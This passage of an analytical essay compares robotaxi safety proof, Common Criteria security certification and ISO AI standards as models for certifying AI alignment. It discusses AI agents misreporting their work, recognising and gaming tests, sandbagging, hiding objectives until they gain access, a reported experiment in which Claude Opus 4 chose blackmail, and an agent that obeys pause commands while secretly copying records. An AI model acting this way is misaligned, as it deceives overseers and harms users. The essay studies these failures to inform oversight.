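miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

A fleet that has some deaths, as any large fleet eventually will, must drive much farther to prove it is safe. If the cars were really 20% safer than people, a company would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving it, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Injury rates can be tested much sooner because injuries are more common than deaths. The fleet could show that it matches the human injury rate by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take about two months. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended rules that produce new evidence, for example through pilot studies, and change in response to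 it.

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. At the pace it gave in an earlier update, over 4 million miles a week, it would have passed the 275-million-mile target in July. But at least two people died in 2025 in crashes where another vehicle hit a Waymo, and counting two deaths raises the target to about 578 million miles. Waymo could exclude deaths caused by other drivers, but it would then have to exclude similar deaths from the human benchmark, which would lower the benchmark and raise the required mileage again.

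Those miles also came from many versions of the software. The calculation assumes that every mile tests the same system, but a change that fixes one fault may introduce another. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argued that changing a single line of the planning software means counting the miles from zero again. That seems too strict if engineers can show that most of the system behaves as before, but there is no agreed rule for how much of the old evidence still counts.

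Suppose a company drives 4 million miles a week and updates its software every six weeks, so each version covers 24 million miles. If nobody dies in that time, the company has shown only that the version's death rate is below about 12.5 per 100 million miles, which is more than 11 times the human rate. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 90 injury crashes over the same distance, so a version that injured people much more often would soon stand out.

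### Rival standards of proof

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about the target. Kalra and Paddock used a 20% improvement on human drivers as an example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, which sells driving systems, thought it reasonable to assume that society would want a thousandfold improvement. They estimated that proving it would take about 30 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that these estimates and one from Volvo rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't affect Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, which they calculated without the normal distribution. Mobileye's figure is, if anything, too low, because a fleet with exactly the maximum death rate allowed by its target would have a 37% chance of driving that far without a death.

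A company also has to choose which human drivers to compare its cars with. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If the death rate for sober drivers were 41% lower than the overall rate, it would be 0.64 per 100 million miles, and the distance the cars would have to drive without a death would rise from 275 million miles to about 466 million.

Engineers can test scenarios instead of driving billions of miles. They list situations, such as a child running out between parked cars, and put the software through each one in a simulator or on a track. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a developer can tune a car to the listed scenarios, and that passing them is weak evidence that the car will handle similar ones. They also distrust simulators, because a simulator that correctly predicts one version's accidents might miss those of the next version if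 that version behaves oddly and confuses human drivers.

Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns careful driving into mathematical rules. A car that follows the rules should never cause an accident, though others may still hit it. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

*d* = *vt* + *at*²/2 + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*c*)

where *v* and *w* are the speeds of the rear and front cars and *t* is the rear car's response time. The rear car might accelerate at up to *a* before it responds and then brakes at *b* or harder, while the front car might brake as hard as *c*.

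Suppose both cars are traveling at 30 meters per second (67 miles per hour), with a response time of half a second, *a* = 2 and *c* = 8 meters per second squared. If *b* is 4, the rear car must stay 79 meters back. If *b* is 6, 39 meters is enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave values such as *b* to discussion with regulators. A high *b* allows cars to drive closer together but is unsafe if wet roads or worn brakes prevent them from stopping that hard.

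*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that cars following RSS don't collide, but the proof covers only motion along the lane in a mathematical model. If a real car's sensors miss the vehicle ahead, the car may hit that vehicle even though its software detects no violation of the rule.

Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organization, published UL 4600 in April 2020. Under this standard, the developer prepares a safety case, which can combine evidence from miles, scenarios and proofs. The standard lists topics that the case has to address, calls for independent assessment, and requires the developer to track indicators after release that would show if an assumption in the case was wrong. A reviewer can therefore point out that the developer has left out a topic, such as how the car treats emergency vehicles. But UL 4600 doesn't set how safe the car must be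 or how much evidence is enough.

### "Careful and competent" drivers in British and UN rules

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British courts already convict people of careless driving if their driving falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver, so lawyers know how to argue about whether a driver met that standard after an accident. Engineers will find it harder to apply the standard before a vehicle is released, because national crash statistics include careless drivers as well as careful ones.

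In 2025, the government said it would allow pilots of driverless taxis from spring 2026 and bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no company has had to satisfy the full system as of late 2026.

UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in January 2021, turned a similar benchmark into numbers for systems that keep a car in its lane on highways. If another car cuts in, the system has to avoid any collision that a competent and careful driver could have avoided. In the regulation's guidance, that driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. An engineer can calculate in which cut-ins this driver would avoid hitting the other car, and test the system on those.

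UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, which combines a safety case with audits of the manufacturer and monitoring of cars in use. They scheduled a vote for June 2026. New UN vehicle regulations usually take at least six months to enter into force after adoption, so manufacturers could not expect to use this one before 2027.

### Cruise's suspension

Neither set of rules applies in California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for the cars and the Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger services. In August 2023, according to KQED, the commission authorized Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors company, to operate driverless cars in San Francisco. Cruise had charged for some driverless rides there since 2022, and the decision let it charge for them across the city at all hours.

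On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian in the city and threw the victim into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour with the pedestrian underneath. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), issued on October 24, gives two grounds for suspending Cruise's permit for commercial service:

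- the cars' performance showed that they were not safe for public operation
- Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety

The second ground concerned a meeting on October 3. According to the order, the video that officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not tell them that the car had moved again. They learned this from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. The DMV also suspended Cruise's permit to test without a driver. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two further grounds for this suspension: that Cruise's conduct posed an unreasonable risk to the public, and that immediate action was needed to protect people on the road. Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

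Cruise said that it had shown officials the full video. In January 2024, lawyers hired by the company concluded that its staff had tried to play it, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. The lawyers also concluded that the staff had not described the dragging aloud. In November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation of the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month, and Cruise never got its driverless permits back.

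The DMV found Cruise's cars unsafe without an agreed standard of proof, and without needing to know whether they crashed less often than human drivers on average. This counts strongly against step 4 of the argument, which claims that a regulator can suspect a system is unsafe but can't find that it is. However, California had let Cruise expand its driverless service only two months earlier. A list of test scenarios could easily have left out a pedestrian thrown under the car by another driver, and regulators learned of the fault only after it had hurt someone.

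### Waymo compared with human drivers

According to Waymo's own figures, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death over the 271.3 million miles than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer with any injury. That is about 3 serious crashes instead of 58, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

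Most of this research comes from Waymo. An early study covering 7.14 million miles, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), listed only authors with Waymo email addresses. The company uses public crash reports that outsiders can check, but it had to make choices about the human benchmark. It assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and it raised the human injury rate to account for them. It also adjusted the benchmark to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and excluded freeways. Waymo acknowledges that nobody has a perfect comparison.

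Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by car insurers, have now reached a similar overall result. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles with 222 billion miles of human driving. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers of the kind people typically report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The results for individual cities match the company's much less closely.

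| City | Police-reportable crashes compared with human drivers (insurers' study) | Injury crashes compared with human drivers (company's figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |

The two columns count different crashes over different periods, and the insurers' sample for Austin was small. Waymo's adjusted benchmark for human drivers may also explain some of the gap in San Francisco, where it is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles.

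The insurers' 68% reduction also depends on a judgment. Robotaxi companies have to report minor bumps that most drivers would never mention, so the researchers had to decide which of 736 reported crashes an ordinary person would have told the police about. They counted 22% of them. If they had counted twice as many of Waymo's crashes, the reduction would have been about 36%. The study is a preprint that Teoh and colleagues have submitted to a journal.

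Researchers could calculate a crash rate for Waymo only because it voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Other companies don't have to disclose comparable figures to federal regulators, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for better federal monitoring. California's new rules will require data on miles traveled. Without such data, people can easily misread the number of crashes. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per mile fell.

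### A good average and recurring faults

California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, despite their favorable safety record on average. On November 5, three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and on November 6 another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. Waymo said that the construction zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries, but the DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because such incidents kept happening where people were working. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers surface streets, so it was of little use in defending the cars' freeway driving.

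Waymo had tried to fix this problem before. After similar incidents in the spring, it paused freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 cars, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update. This was the sixth for Waymo's fleet, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* The cars later returned to freeways, where the November incidents occurred.

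In December 2025, Waymo recalled over 3,000 cars because they could pass school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, opened an inquiry on November 9, 2026, into whether the update meant to fix this had worked. Most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

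On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo was still developing a remedy, and the other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

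A car with a low crash rate can still have a persistent fault, because it can avoid most ordinary accidents but mishandle a rare situation. Waymo's repeated repairs also suggest that showing a fault exists is much easier than showing it is gone. California has no numerical test for lifting the freeway ban. Waymo has to satisfy the DMV that it has taken "effective corrective actions", so officials must judge the evidence much as they would judge a safety case.

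### What carries over to alignment

California lets autonomous cars onto the road without first settling the dispute about proof. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules from April that require a company to test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to offer a commercial service. The company must also submit a structured safety case and, for light vehicles, drive 50,000 miles in each testing phase. Even with no crashes, that distance shows only that the crash rate is below about 60 per million miles, which is more than 30 times the human rate of reported crashes. The mileage requirement filters out bad systems, and regulators rely on being able to find and respond to faults afterwards.

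Many robotaxi faults are visible because the cars drive in public. Austin's school district documented 19 violations involving its buses, and anyone can compare what a car did with traffic law. Some misaligned behavior is as easy to see, but if an AI agent gives a misleading account of its work, the customer may have no reason to check. A car's normal behavior is also easier to observe than an agent's. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and pollute less during them, but researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Evaluators could likewise monitor AI agents during real work, provided the agents can't tell which work will be checked.

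A human baseline would also work for some jobs other than driving. A company could give human programmers and a coding agent the same access and count how often each exceeds it, which would partly define a careful and competent programmer. The company would first have to collect the human figures, since nobody keeps national statistics on this as governments do on crashes. Even then, the comparison would be a poor guide to an agent that can run thousands of copies of itself at once.

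Regulators could withdraw permission for an AI model, as they can for autonomous vehicles, if the law gave them that power and the developer still controlled the model. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately or, under the April rules, restrict a fleet's size, location or speed. A regulator with similar powers could order a developer to cut off access to a model that runs on the developer's own servers. SB 53 gives California's officials no such power over AI models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy.

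Gradual rollout may be the hardest condition to reproduce. In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle, after Waymo had years of experience in smaller areas. AI developers can also start with a few customers, but they may replace a model before they have learned much about it. Gradual rollout also protects the public only if faults appear while the rollout is still small. A robotaxi that mishandles construction zones will do so whether the company has 100 cars or 4,000, but a deceptive model might behave well through every early stage and misbehave only after people had given it enough access to do serious damage.

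## Whether meeting agreed criteria shows the property: Common Criteria security certification

A flaw in a security chip can stay hidden until somebody looks for it, as a model's hidden objective might, whereas a robotaxi that mishandles a construction zone does so in public. Since about 2000, security engineers have had agreed criteria for judging products, the Common Criteria, which ISO and IEC publish as standard 15408. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) counts 5,394 products that had earned certificates by November 2023. Researchers have since found serious flaws in some of those products, so we can examine how reliably a certificate showed that a product was secure.

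### How a product gets a certificate

The process has four main steps:

1. The vendor defines the "target of evaluation", the part of the product that the laboratory will examine. Everything outside it belongs to the "operational environment", and the evaluators assume that it works properly.
2. The vendor writes a "security target", which lists what the product claims to do and the conditions of use it assumes. Many vendors base it on a "protection profile", a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls or smart cards.
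3. A licensed laboratory, which the vendor chooses and pays, sets up the product from the vendor's own manual, tests the claims and looks for vulnerabilities.
4. A national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which more than 30 countries recognize.

Patel (2026), who used to evaluate products at an American laboratory, explains in *SoK* that the certificate applies only to one version of the product in one configuration. The process can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The security target and certification report are public, but the laboratory's detailed technical report is confidential.

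The certificate may also give an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL). Each level includes a search for vulnerabilities, graded from 1 to 5 on the AVA_VAN scale. At grade 5, the product should resist attackers with considerable skill, time and equipment.

| Level | The standard's name for it | Minimum AVA_VAN grade |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | 1 |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | 2 |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | 2 |
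| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | 3 |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | 4 |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | 5 |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | 5 |

A plus sign, as in EAL4+, means that the vendor added requirements from outside the level's standard package.

The evaluation assurance level (EAL) records how thoroughly the laboratory examined the vendor's claims, not how secure the product is. Suppose one firewall claims only to ask administrators for a password and earns EAL5, while another claims to block 20 kinds of attack and earns EAL2. Most buyers would be safer with the second, even though the laboratory examined the first more thoroughly. According to a passage quoted in TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005), buyers can be more confident that an EAL4 product performs as advertised,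 but it "will not necessarily provide more security" than an EAL2 product.

### Windows 2000 and its friendly users

In October 2002, Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had earned an EAL4 certificate, which the company "heavily touted", according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). The full rating was EAL4+, because Microsoft added a requirement about how it fixes flaws. Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* says the certificate covered Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one further fix.

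The laboratory had used a protection profile that assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, criticized this assumption in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, taking it to mean that nobody should connect the certified system to the internet or use it for email. The profile describes the risk in its environment as "moderate", but Shapiro (2002) warned in a mailing list post, *Windows 2000 declared secure*, that people who worked with the Common Criteria tended toward "grade inflation", somewhat exaggerating what the levels achieved.

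In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread over the internet by exploiting a flaw in Windows 2000 and related systems. The certified version contained the faulty code, but the evaluation did not cover the attack because the protection profile was based on the assumption that strangers on the network would not attack. The laboratory could therefore have done everything the standard required and still certified a system that was unsafe for most buyers.

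Jarvis (2004), replying in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, blamed readers who overstate what an assurance level means. As a partial remedy, the METU university course *Data Protection and Security* suggests writing the rating as "CAPP/EAL4". CAPP is the name of the profile, so a reader would at least know where to look up the assumptions.

### Flaws that evaluators missed

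The failures of certified chips are more troubling, because laboratories had examined the faulty parts. In October 2017, a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in Czechia disclosed a flaw called ROCA in a software library by the German chipmaker Infineon. The library generated keys for RSA encryption, which is secure only if nobody can find the two prime numbers behind a public key, but it chose those primes too predictably. The team estimated that an attacker could break a common 2,048-bit key in at most about 140 years on one processor core, or about seven weeks on 1,000 cores.

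Infineon's certificates covered the library, and the evaluators claimed resistance to highly capable attackers, so the flaw they missed was within their scope. The flaw had wide consequences because other certified products contained the same chips. Janovsky and colleagues found in *Chain of trust* that 77 certified products referred, directly or through other products, to a single chip with the faulty library.

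TPM-FAIL, a vulnerability disclosed in 2019, affected chips that store a computer's secret keys. One of them, made by STMicroelectronics, had been certified in France in 2018. The time this chip took to produce a digital signature varied slightly with a secret number, so an attacker who timed enough signatures could work out the key. Signing is one of such a chip's main functions, and evaluations normally cover it. The laboratory therefore probably missed a flaw that was within the scope of its evaluation, although its full report isn't public.

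The longest-lived of these flaws is EUCLEAK, which Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab disclosed in 2024. It also concerned signatures and Infineon's library, but Roche found the leak by measuring electromagnetic signals from the chip, and he could use it to clone a YubiKey, a small device that people use to log in securely. NinjaLab wrote that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and about 80 certification evaluations. A reader's comment on Schneier's *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack* (2024) repeats NinjaLab's statement that the vulnerable part of the library went through these evaluations, at AVA_VAN grades 4 and 5, which means that evaluators again missed a flaw within their scope.

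If the 80 evaluations had been independent and equally likely to find the flaw, the rule of three would put that chance below about 4%. But evaluators can reuse earlier results when a component already has a certificate, so there were probably far fewer than 80 new searches, and the passes are weaker evidence than 80 independent ones would be.

Patel explains that such flaws get through because the standard's supporting documents can give evaluators steps for testing a claimed function, but no such steps exist for finding an unknown vulnerability. The evaluator has to search public sources, guess what might be wrong and test the guess, so the result depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and time. Researchers defeated one certified device for entering card PINs by cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire inside, a cheap attack that apparently nobody at the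 laboratory had thought of.

Most security requirements also state what a product must not do, and this is hard to document. If an evaluator enters a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows that the device closed the connection but not why. Alignment evaluators have a similar problem when a coding agent leaves a forbidden database alone. The agent may have respected the boundary, failed to notice the database, or recognized that it was being tested.

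Patel based this account partly on work at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021 and doesn't claim to know how often each kind of failure occurs.

### What 5,356 certificates reveal

The sec-certs project at Masaryk University has tried to measure vulnerabilities in certified products. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) collected the public documents for 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and wrote software to match the products with the US government's database of known vulnerabilities. They found at least one vulnerability for 362 products, or about 7%. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. The most common kinds were similar to those in open-source software, which is mostly uncertified.

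The team then checked whether products with higher EALs had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. It used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The correlation between EAL and the number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, too weak to distinguish from chance. The correlation between EAL and the average severity of a product's vulnerabilities was −0.28. Products that underwent a deeper vulnerability analysis also tended to have less severe flaws, with a correlation of −0.34. A more thorough examination may therefore prevent some of the worst flaws, although products at higher levels may also be simpler or come from more careful companies.

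The study cannot show whether certification makes products safer, because it has no comparison group of similar products without certificates. It also leaves smart cards out of these correlations. The team could match only two distinct vulnerabilities to smart cards, one of them ROCA, and noted that the industry doesn't use the public database as its main way to report flaws. In a sample of 100 certificates, about 89% of the software's matches were correct. The software also counted flaws in parts of a product outside the target of evaluation.

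Janovsky and colleagues also read 25 official updates to certificates for products with known vulnerabilities. In one case, the vendor took three years after certification to fix three flaws that were public before the product was certified. Several other updates contained the claim that a flaw lay outside the evaluated scope, but the reasons appeared only in a confidential report.

### The case for certification

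Defenders of certification can reply that no certificate promises perfect security, and that evaluations make attacks harder. Smart card evaluators try to measure that difficulty by giving each successful attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. A card can earn the highest AVA_VAN grade only if they can find no successful attack that scores below 31 points.

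EUCLEAK gives this defense some support. Roche first had to find a smart card with a similar chip that could run his own programs, to learn how the library worked. That card had its own EAL5+ certificate, according to his slides, *EUCLEAK*. He then needed physical access to the YubiKey and about €11,000 worth of equipment, according to Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks*. Most thieves would look for an easier target. But banks and governments would probably have demanded strong chips even without the Common Criteria, so this is weak evidence that certification made attacks harder. The defense doesn't work for ROCA, because an attacker needed only the public key and some rented computers.

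There is much better evidence that outsiders can see what an evaluation left out. One network camera was certified on the assumption that its local network was always trustworthy, and its published report says that attackers have "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to it. Any buyer who reads the report can decide whether this is true of their own building.

Public documents also helped researchers trace a flaw called Minerva in a smart card made by Athena. The card used another certified component, whose security target described two sets of functions, "secure" and "fast". The fast ones offered no protection against attackers who measured the chip while it worked. The researchers concluded that the card's designers had probably used the fast functions by mistake.

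Certificates affected by a flaw can be hard to find. On June 20, 2017, an official memo warned EU governments about the flaw now known as ROCA and named two affected products. Estonia's government learned only in September that its national identity cards were vulnerable, shortly before an election in which people could use them to vote online. The cards used a different certified chip with the same library. Janovsky and colleagues later found that following the references from the two named products would not have led to Estonia's certificate. An expert would have had to recognize that the affected products shared the library and search for every chip that contained it.

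### Reforms in the United States and Europe

The American scheme has dropped the EALs in favor of "exact conformance". Officials publish a protection profile for each category of product, and every product in the category must meet the same requirements, no more and no fewer. This makes two certified firewalls comparable, and a vendor can no longer earn a high assurance level for trivial claims. The profiles also prescribe the tests. If a security target lists 12 encryption options, the evaluator tries each one and may find that only nine work.

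The scheme gave up depth in its evaluations. Patel says that evaluators under these profiles generally search public sources for known vulnerabilities and test whether the product resists an attacker with basic abilities. Such an evaluation would be very unlikely to catch a flaw like EUCLEAK.

Because the tests are public, vendors can run them first and fix what fails. This is good for firewalls, since fixing one to reject forged credentials makes it a better firewall. It is riskier for AI models, which may only learn to recognize the tests. Patel adds that exact conformance depends on being able to list what a product should do, and that nobody has worked out how to write such a requirement even for a simple machine learning classifier.

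The European Union has replaced its members' national schemes with a single one, the EUCC, which still uses the Common Criteria. Member states could issue EUCC certificates from February 27, 2025, and France issued the first two that spring, according to *First EUCC Cybersecurity Certificates Set Sails from France* (2025) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national schemes could not issue new certificates from March 2026, according to *One Year of EUCC* by the testing company atsec.

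The EUCC has two levels, which reflect the risk of the product's intended use. "Substantial" requires an AVA_VAN grade of 1 or 2, and "high" requires a grade of 3, 4 or 5 (atsec's *IT Evaluation & Assessment*). The rating therefore now depends on how hard somebody tried to break the product, which is closer to what buyers want to know. EALs are still used. The first certificate from atsec's own certification body, for a program that erases files, was at "substantial" with EAL2 (atsec's *Our First EUCC Certificate*). But evaluations at grades 4 and 5 missed EUCLEAK, so a "high" rating would not have ruled it out.

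Neither reform fully solves the problem of updates. When a vendor releases a security fix, customers have to choose between the certified version, with its known flaw, and a safer version that the certificate doesn't cover. In December 2025, the EU amended its rules on how certificates carry over to changed products, according to ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme*. The same problem would arise with an alignment certificate every time a developer retrained the model or gave it a new tool.

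### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI companies. At each higher level, the auditors get more access and rely less on what the company tells them. Miles Brundage leads AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors get or do | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
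|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Question several versions of one system; read some internal documents; run their own tests | Practices that differ from the documents; anything deliberately hidden | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Partial access to key systems' internals; staff interviews; repeat some of the company's tests | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
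| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; power to examine any decision; continuous monitoring | Highly sophisticated deception; unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

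Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When they wrote, auditors had already tried AAL-1 in pilots. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

The proposal avoids some weaknesses of the Common Criteria. A Common Criteria vendor can define the target of evaluation to include only the most secure part of a product, but the proposal's auditors would consider the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Their conclusions would also lapse when an important assumption stopped being true, for example because the company had changed the system.

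Like the EALs, however, the AALs grade the examination. Brundage and colleagues define each level by how confident the auditor is in the conclusions, and point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. This makes the difference between how sure the auditor is and how good the result is harder to miss than under the Common Criteria, where only products that pass get a certificate. But a headline that a company "achieved AAL-3" could still mislead people, as Windows 2000's EAL4 did.

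The levels also deal mainly with deception by the company. An example conclusion at AAL-1 is that auditors found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An example at AAL-4 is that hardware checks and cryptographic records confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on further training. Such confirmation would be valuable in a treaty between rival countries, but even an honest company can be unaware that its model has a hidden objective.

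The auditors would consider alignment, since one of the four kinds of risk in the proposal is unintended behavior, including the pursuit of a wrong goal. From AAL-2, they would check whether a model was deliberately doing badly on tests, and at AAL-3 they would study its internal workings in depth. Better access to the company's records doesn't remove the limits these methods have in any evaluation.

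The levels also don't define a good result. Brundage and colleagues treat auditing as separate from setting standards, so auditors could compare a company with its own policies, the law or the industry's best practice. If the coding agent's developer had promised a violation rate below 1% in its tests, an AAL-4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that it had kept the promise, but the audit would not establish whether 1% was low enough.

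### A protection profile for coding agents

Officials could write something like a protection profile for coding agents. It might require developers to list every tool and account outside the evaluated scope, test the agent on work with no sign of monitoring, and let an outside team try to make it exceed its permissions. A reader could then see within an hour that one developer had left out the tests with no sign of monitoring, or that another had assumed no customer would give the agent a malicious file. The Common Criteria are good evidence that an agreed standard makes such gaps easy to find, which supports the argument for writing one.

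The certificates for Infineon's library are equally good evidence that a product can have no visible gaps and still lack the property. Nobody reading them could have pointed out that a test to expose EUCLEAK was missing, because nobody had thought of one. An agent with a hidden objective could likewise meet every requirement in the profile. Smart card evaluators can at least estimate the resources an attack would take, but alignment evaluators have no comparable scale for how well a model could conceal its aims. An official could use the profile to refuse an agent and give exact reasons, but if the official approved one, the public would know only that its developer had supplied the required evidence.

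## Whether AI standards bodies address alignment

The obvious candidates to write a protection profile for coding agents are the committees that already write AI standards. The main international one is SC 42, which ISO and IEC run jointly. ISO's list of the committee's work in June 2026 had more than 90 entries, on subjects from training data to "AI-enhanced nudging". Alignment, deception and loss of control do not appear in any of the titles, though one document deals with controllability and several with testing.

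### Management systems, processes, tests and products

Four kinds of standard could apply to a company that makes ladders:

- A management-system standard covers how managers run the company. It might require a safety policy and a procedure for handling complaints.
- A process standard covers the steps in a piece of work, such as listing the ways a ladder could break before designing one.
- A test-method standard covers how to measure something, for example where to hang a weight on the ladder and how long to leave it there.
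- A product standard sets what the ladder itself must do, such as hold 150 kilograms.

A company can handle complaints well and list every way its ladders could break, and still sell ladders that break. An AI developer could likewise handle complaints and list risks well, and still release a misaligned model. Only a test-method or product standard could state what an aligned model must show. A test method might define how to count the times a coding agent exceeds its permissions, and a product standard would set how many times are acceptable.

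ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard published in 2023, requires an organization to set an AI policy, assess the risks and effects of its systems, and audit its own work. The organization must also define how it verifies and validates those systems, but it chooses the criteria itself, so a developer with weak criteria can comply.

*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) draws on interviews with 50 experts on AI standards, who said that few organizations had adopted the international ones. ISO/IEC 42001 was an exception, and Anthropic was among its users. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. That June, it published an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in most of the runs where the model said the situation was real. The company had not broken the standard, which sets no limit on what a model may do. Good management may even make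 a company more likely to run and publish such experiments. But customers could not tell from the certificate how the model would behave.

ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks, and ISO/IEC 22989 defines terms. Neither includes a pass-or-fail test for models. The committee responsible for these standards is also drafting guidance on the risks of generative AI. An ISO proposal on that subject says that learning from users' feedback can achieve "better alignment with human preference". Matching preferences is narrower than alignment, since a model that flatters its users may match their preferences while misleading them about its work.

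### A standard for controllability

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) comes closest to addressing alignment. ISO/IEC consider a system controllable if it accepts and carries out instructions from a controller, who may be a person or another outside agent, and shows its state well enough for the controller to control it.

Suppose the coding agent can be running, waiting for approval, paused or stopped. A tester could send 1,000 pause commands at random moments and check in the log that the agent paused each time. While running, an agent that passed might still schedule a script to copy customer records at midnight. ISO/IEC define an "out of control state" as an unsafe one in which the system cannot receive or carry out instructions, so by that definition this agent would never be out of control.

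The condition that a system show its state might exclude an agent that misreports its work. But ISO/IEC defines a state as consisting of internal parameters and observable characteristics, and nobody can yet reliably infer a hidden aim from either.

A note in ISO/IEC TS 8200 counts uncertain states as unsafe. If regulators applied this rule to alignment, a model whose aims were uncertain would count as unsafe until its developer removed the uncertainty, much as advocates of putting the burden of proof on developers want. However, the rule applies to a system's operating states, not its aims. TS 8200 also says that controllability can be important for systems whose behavior engineers cannot fully verify, which makes controllability a partial substitute for alignment more than a test of it.

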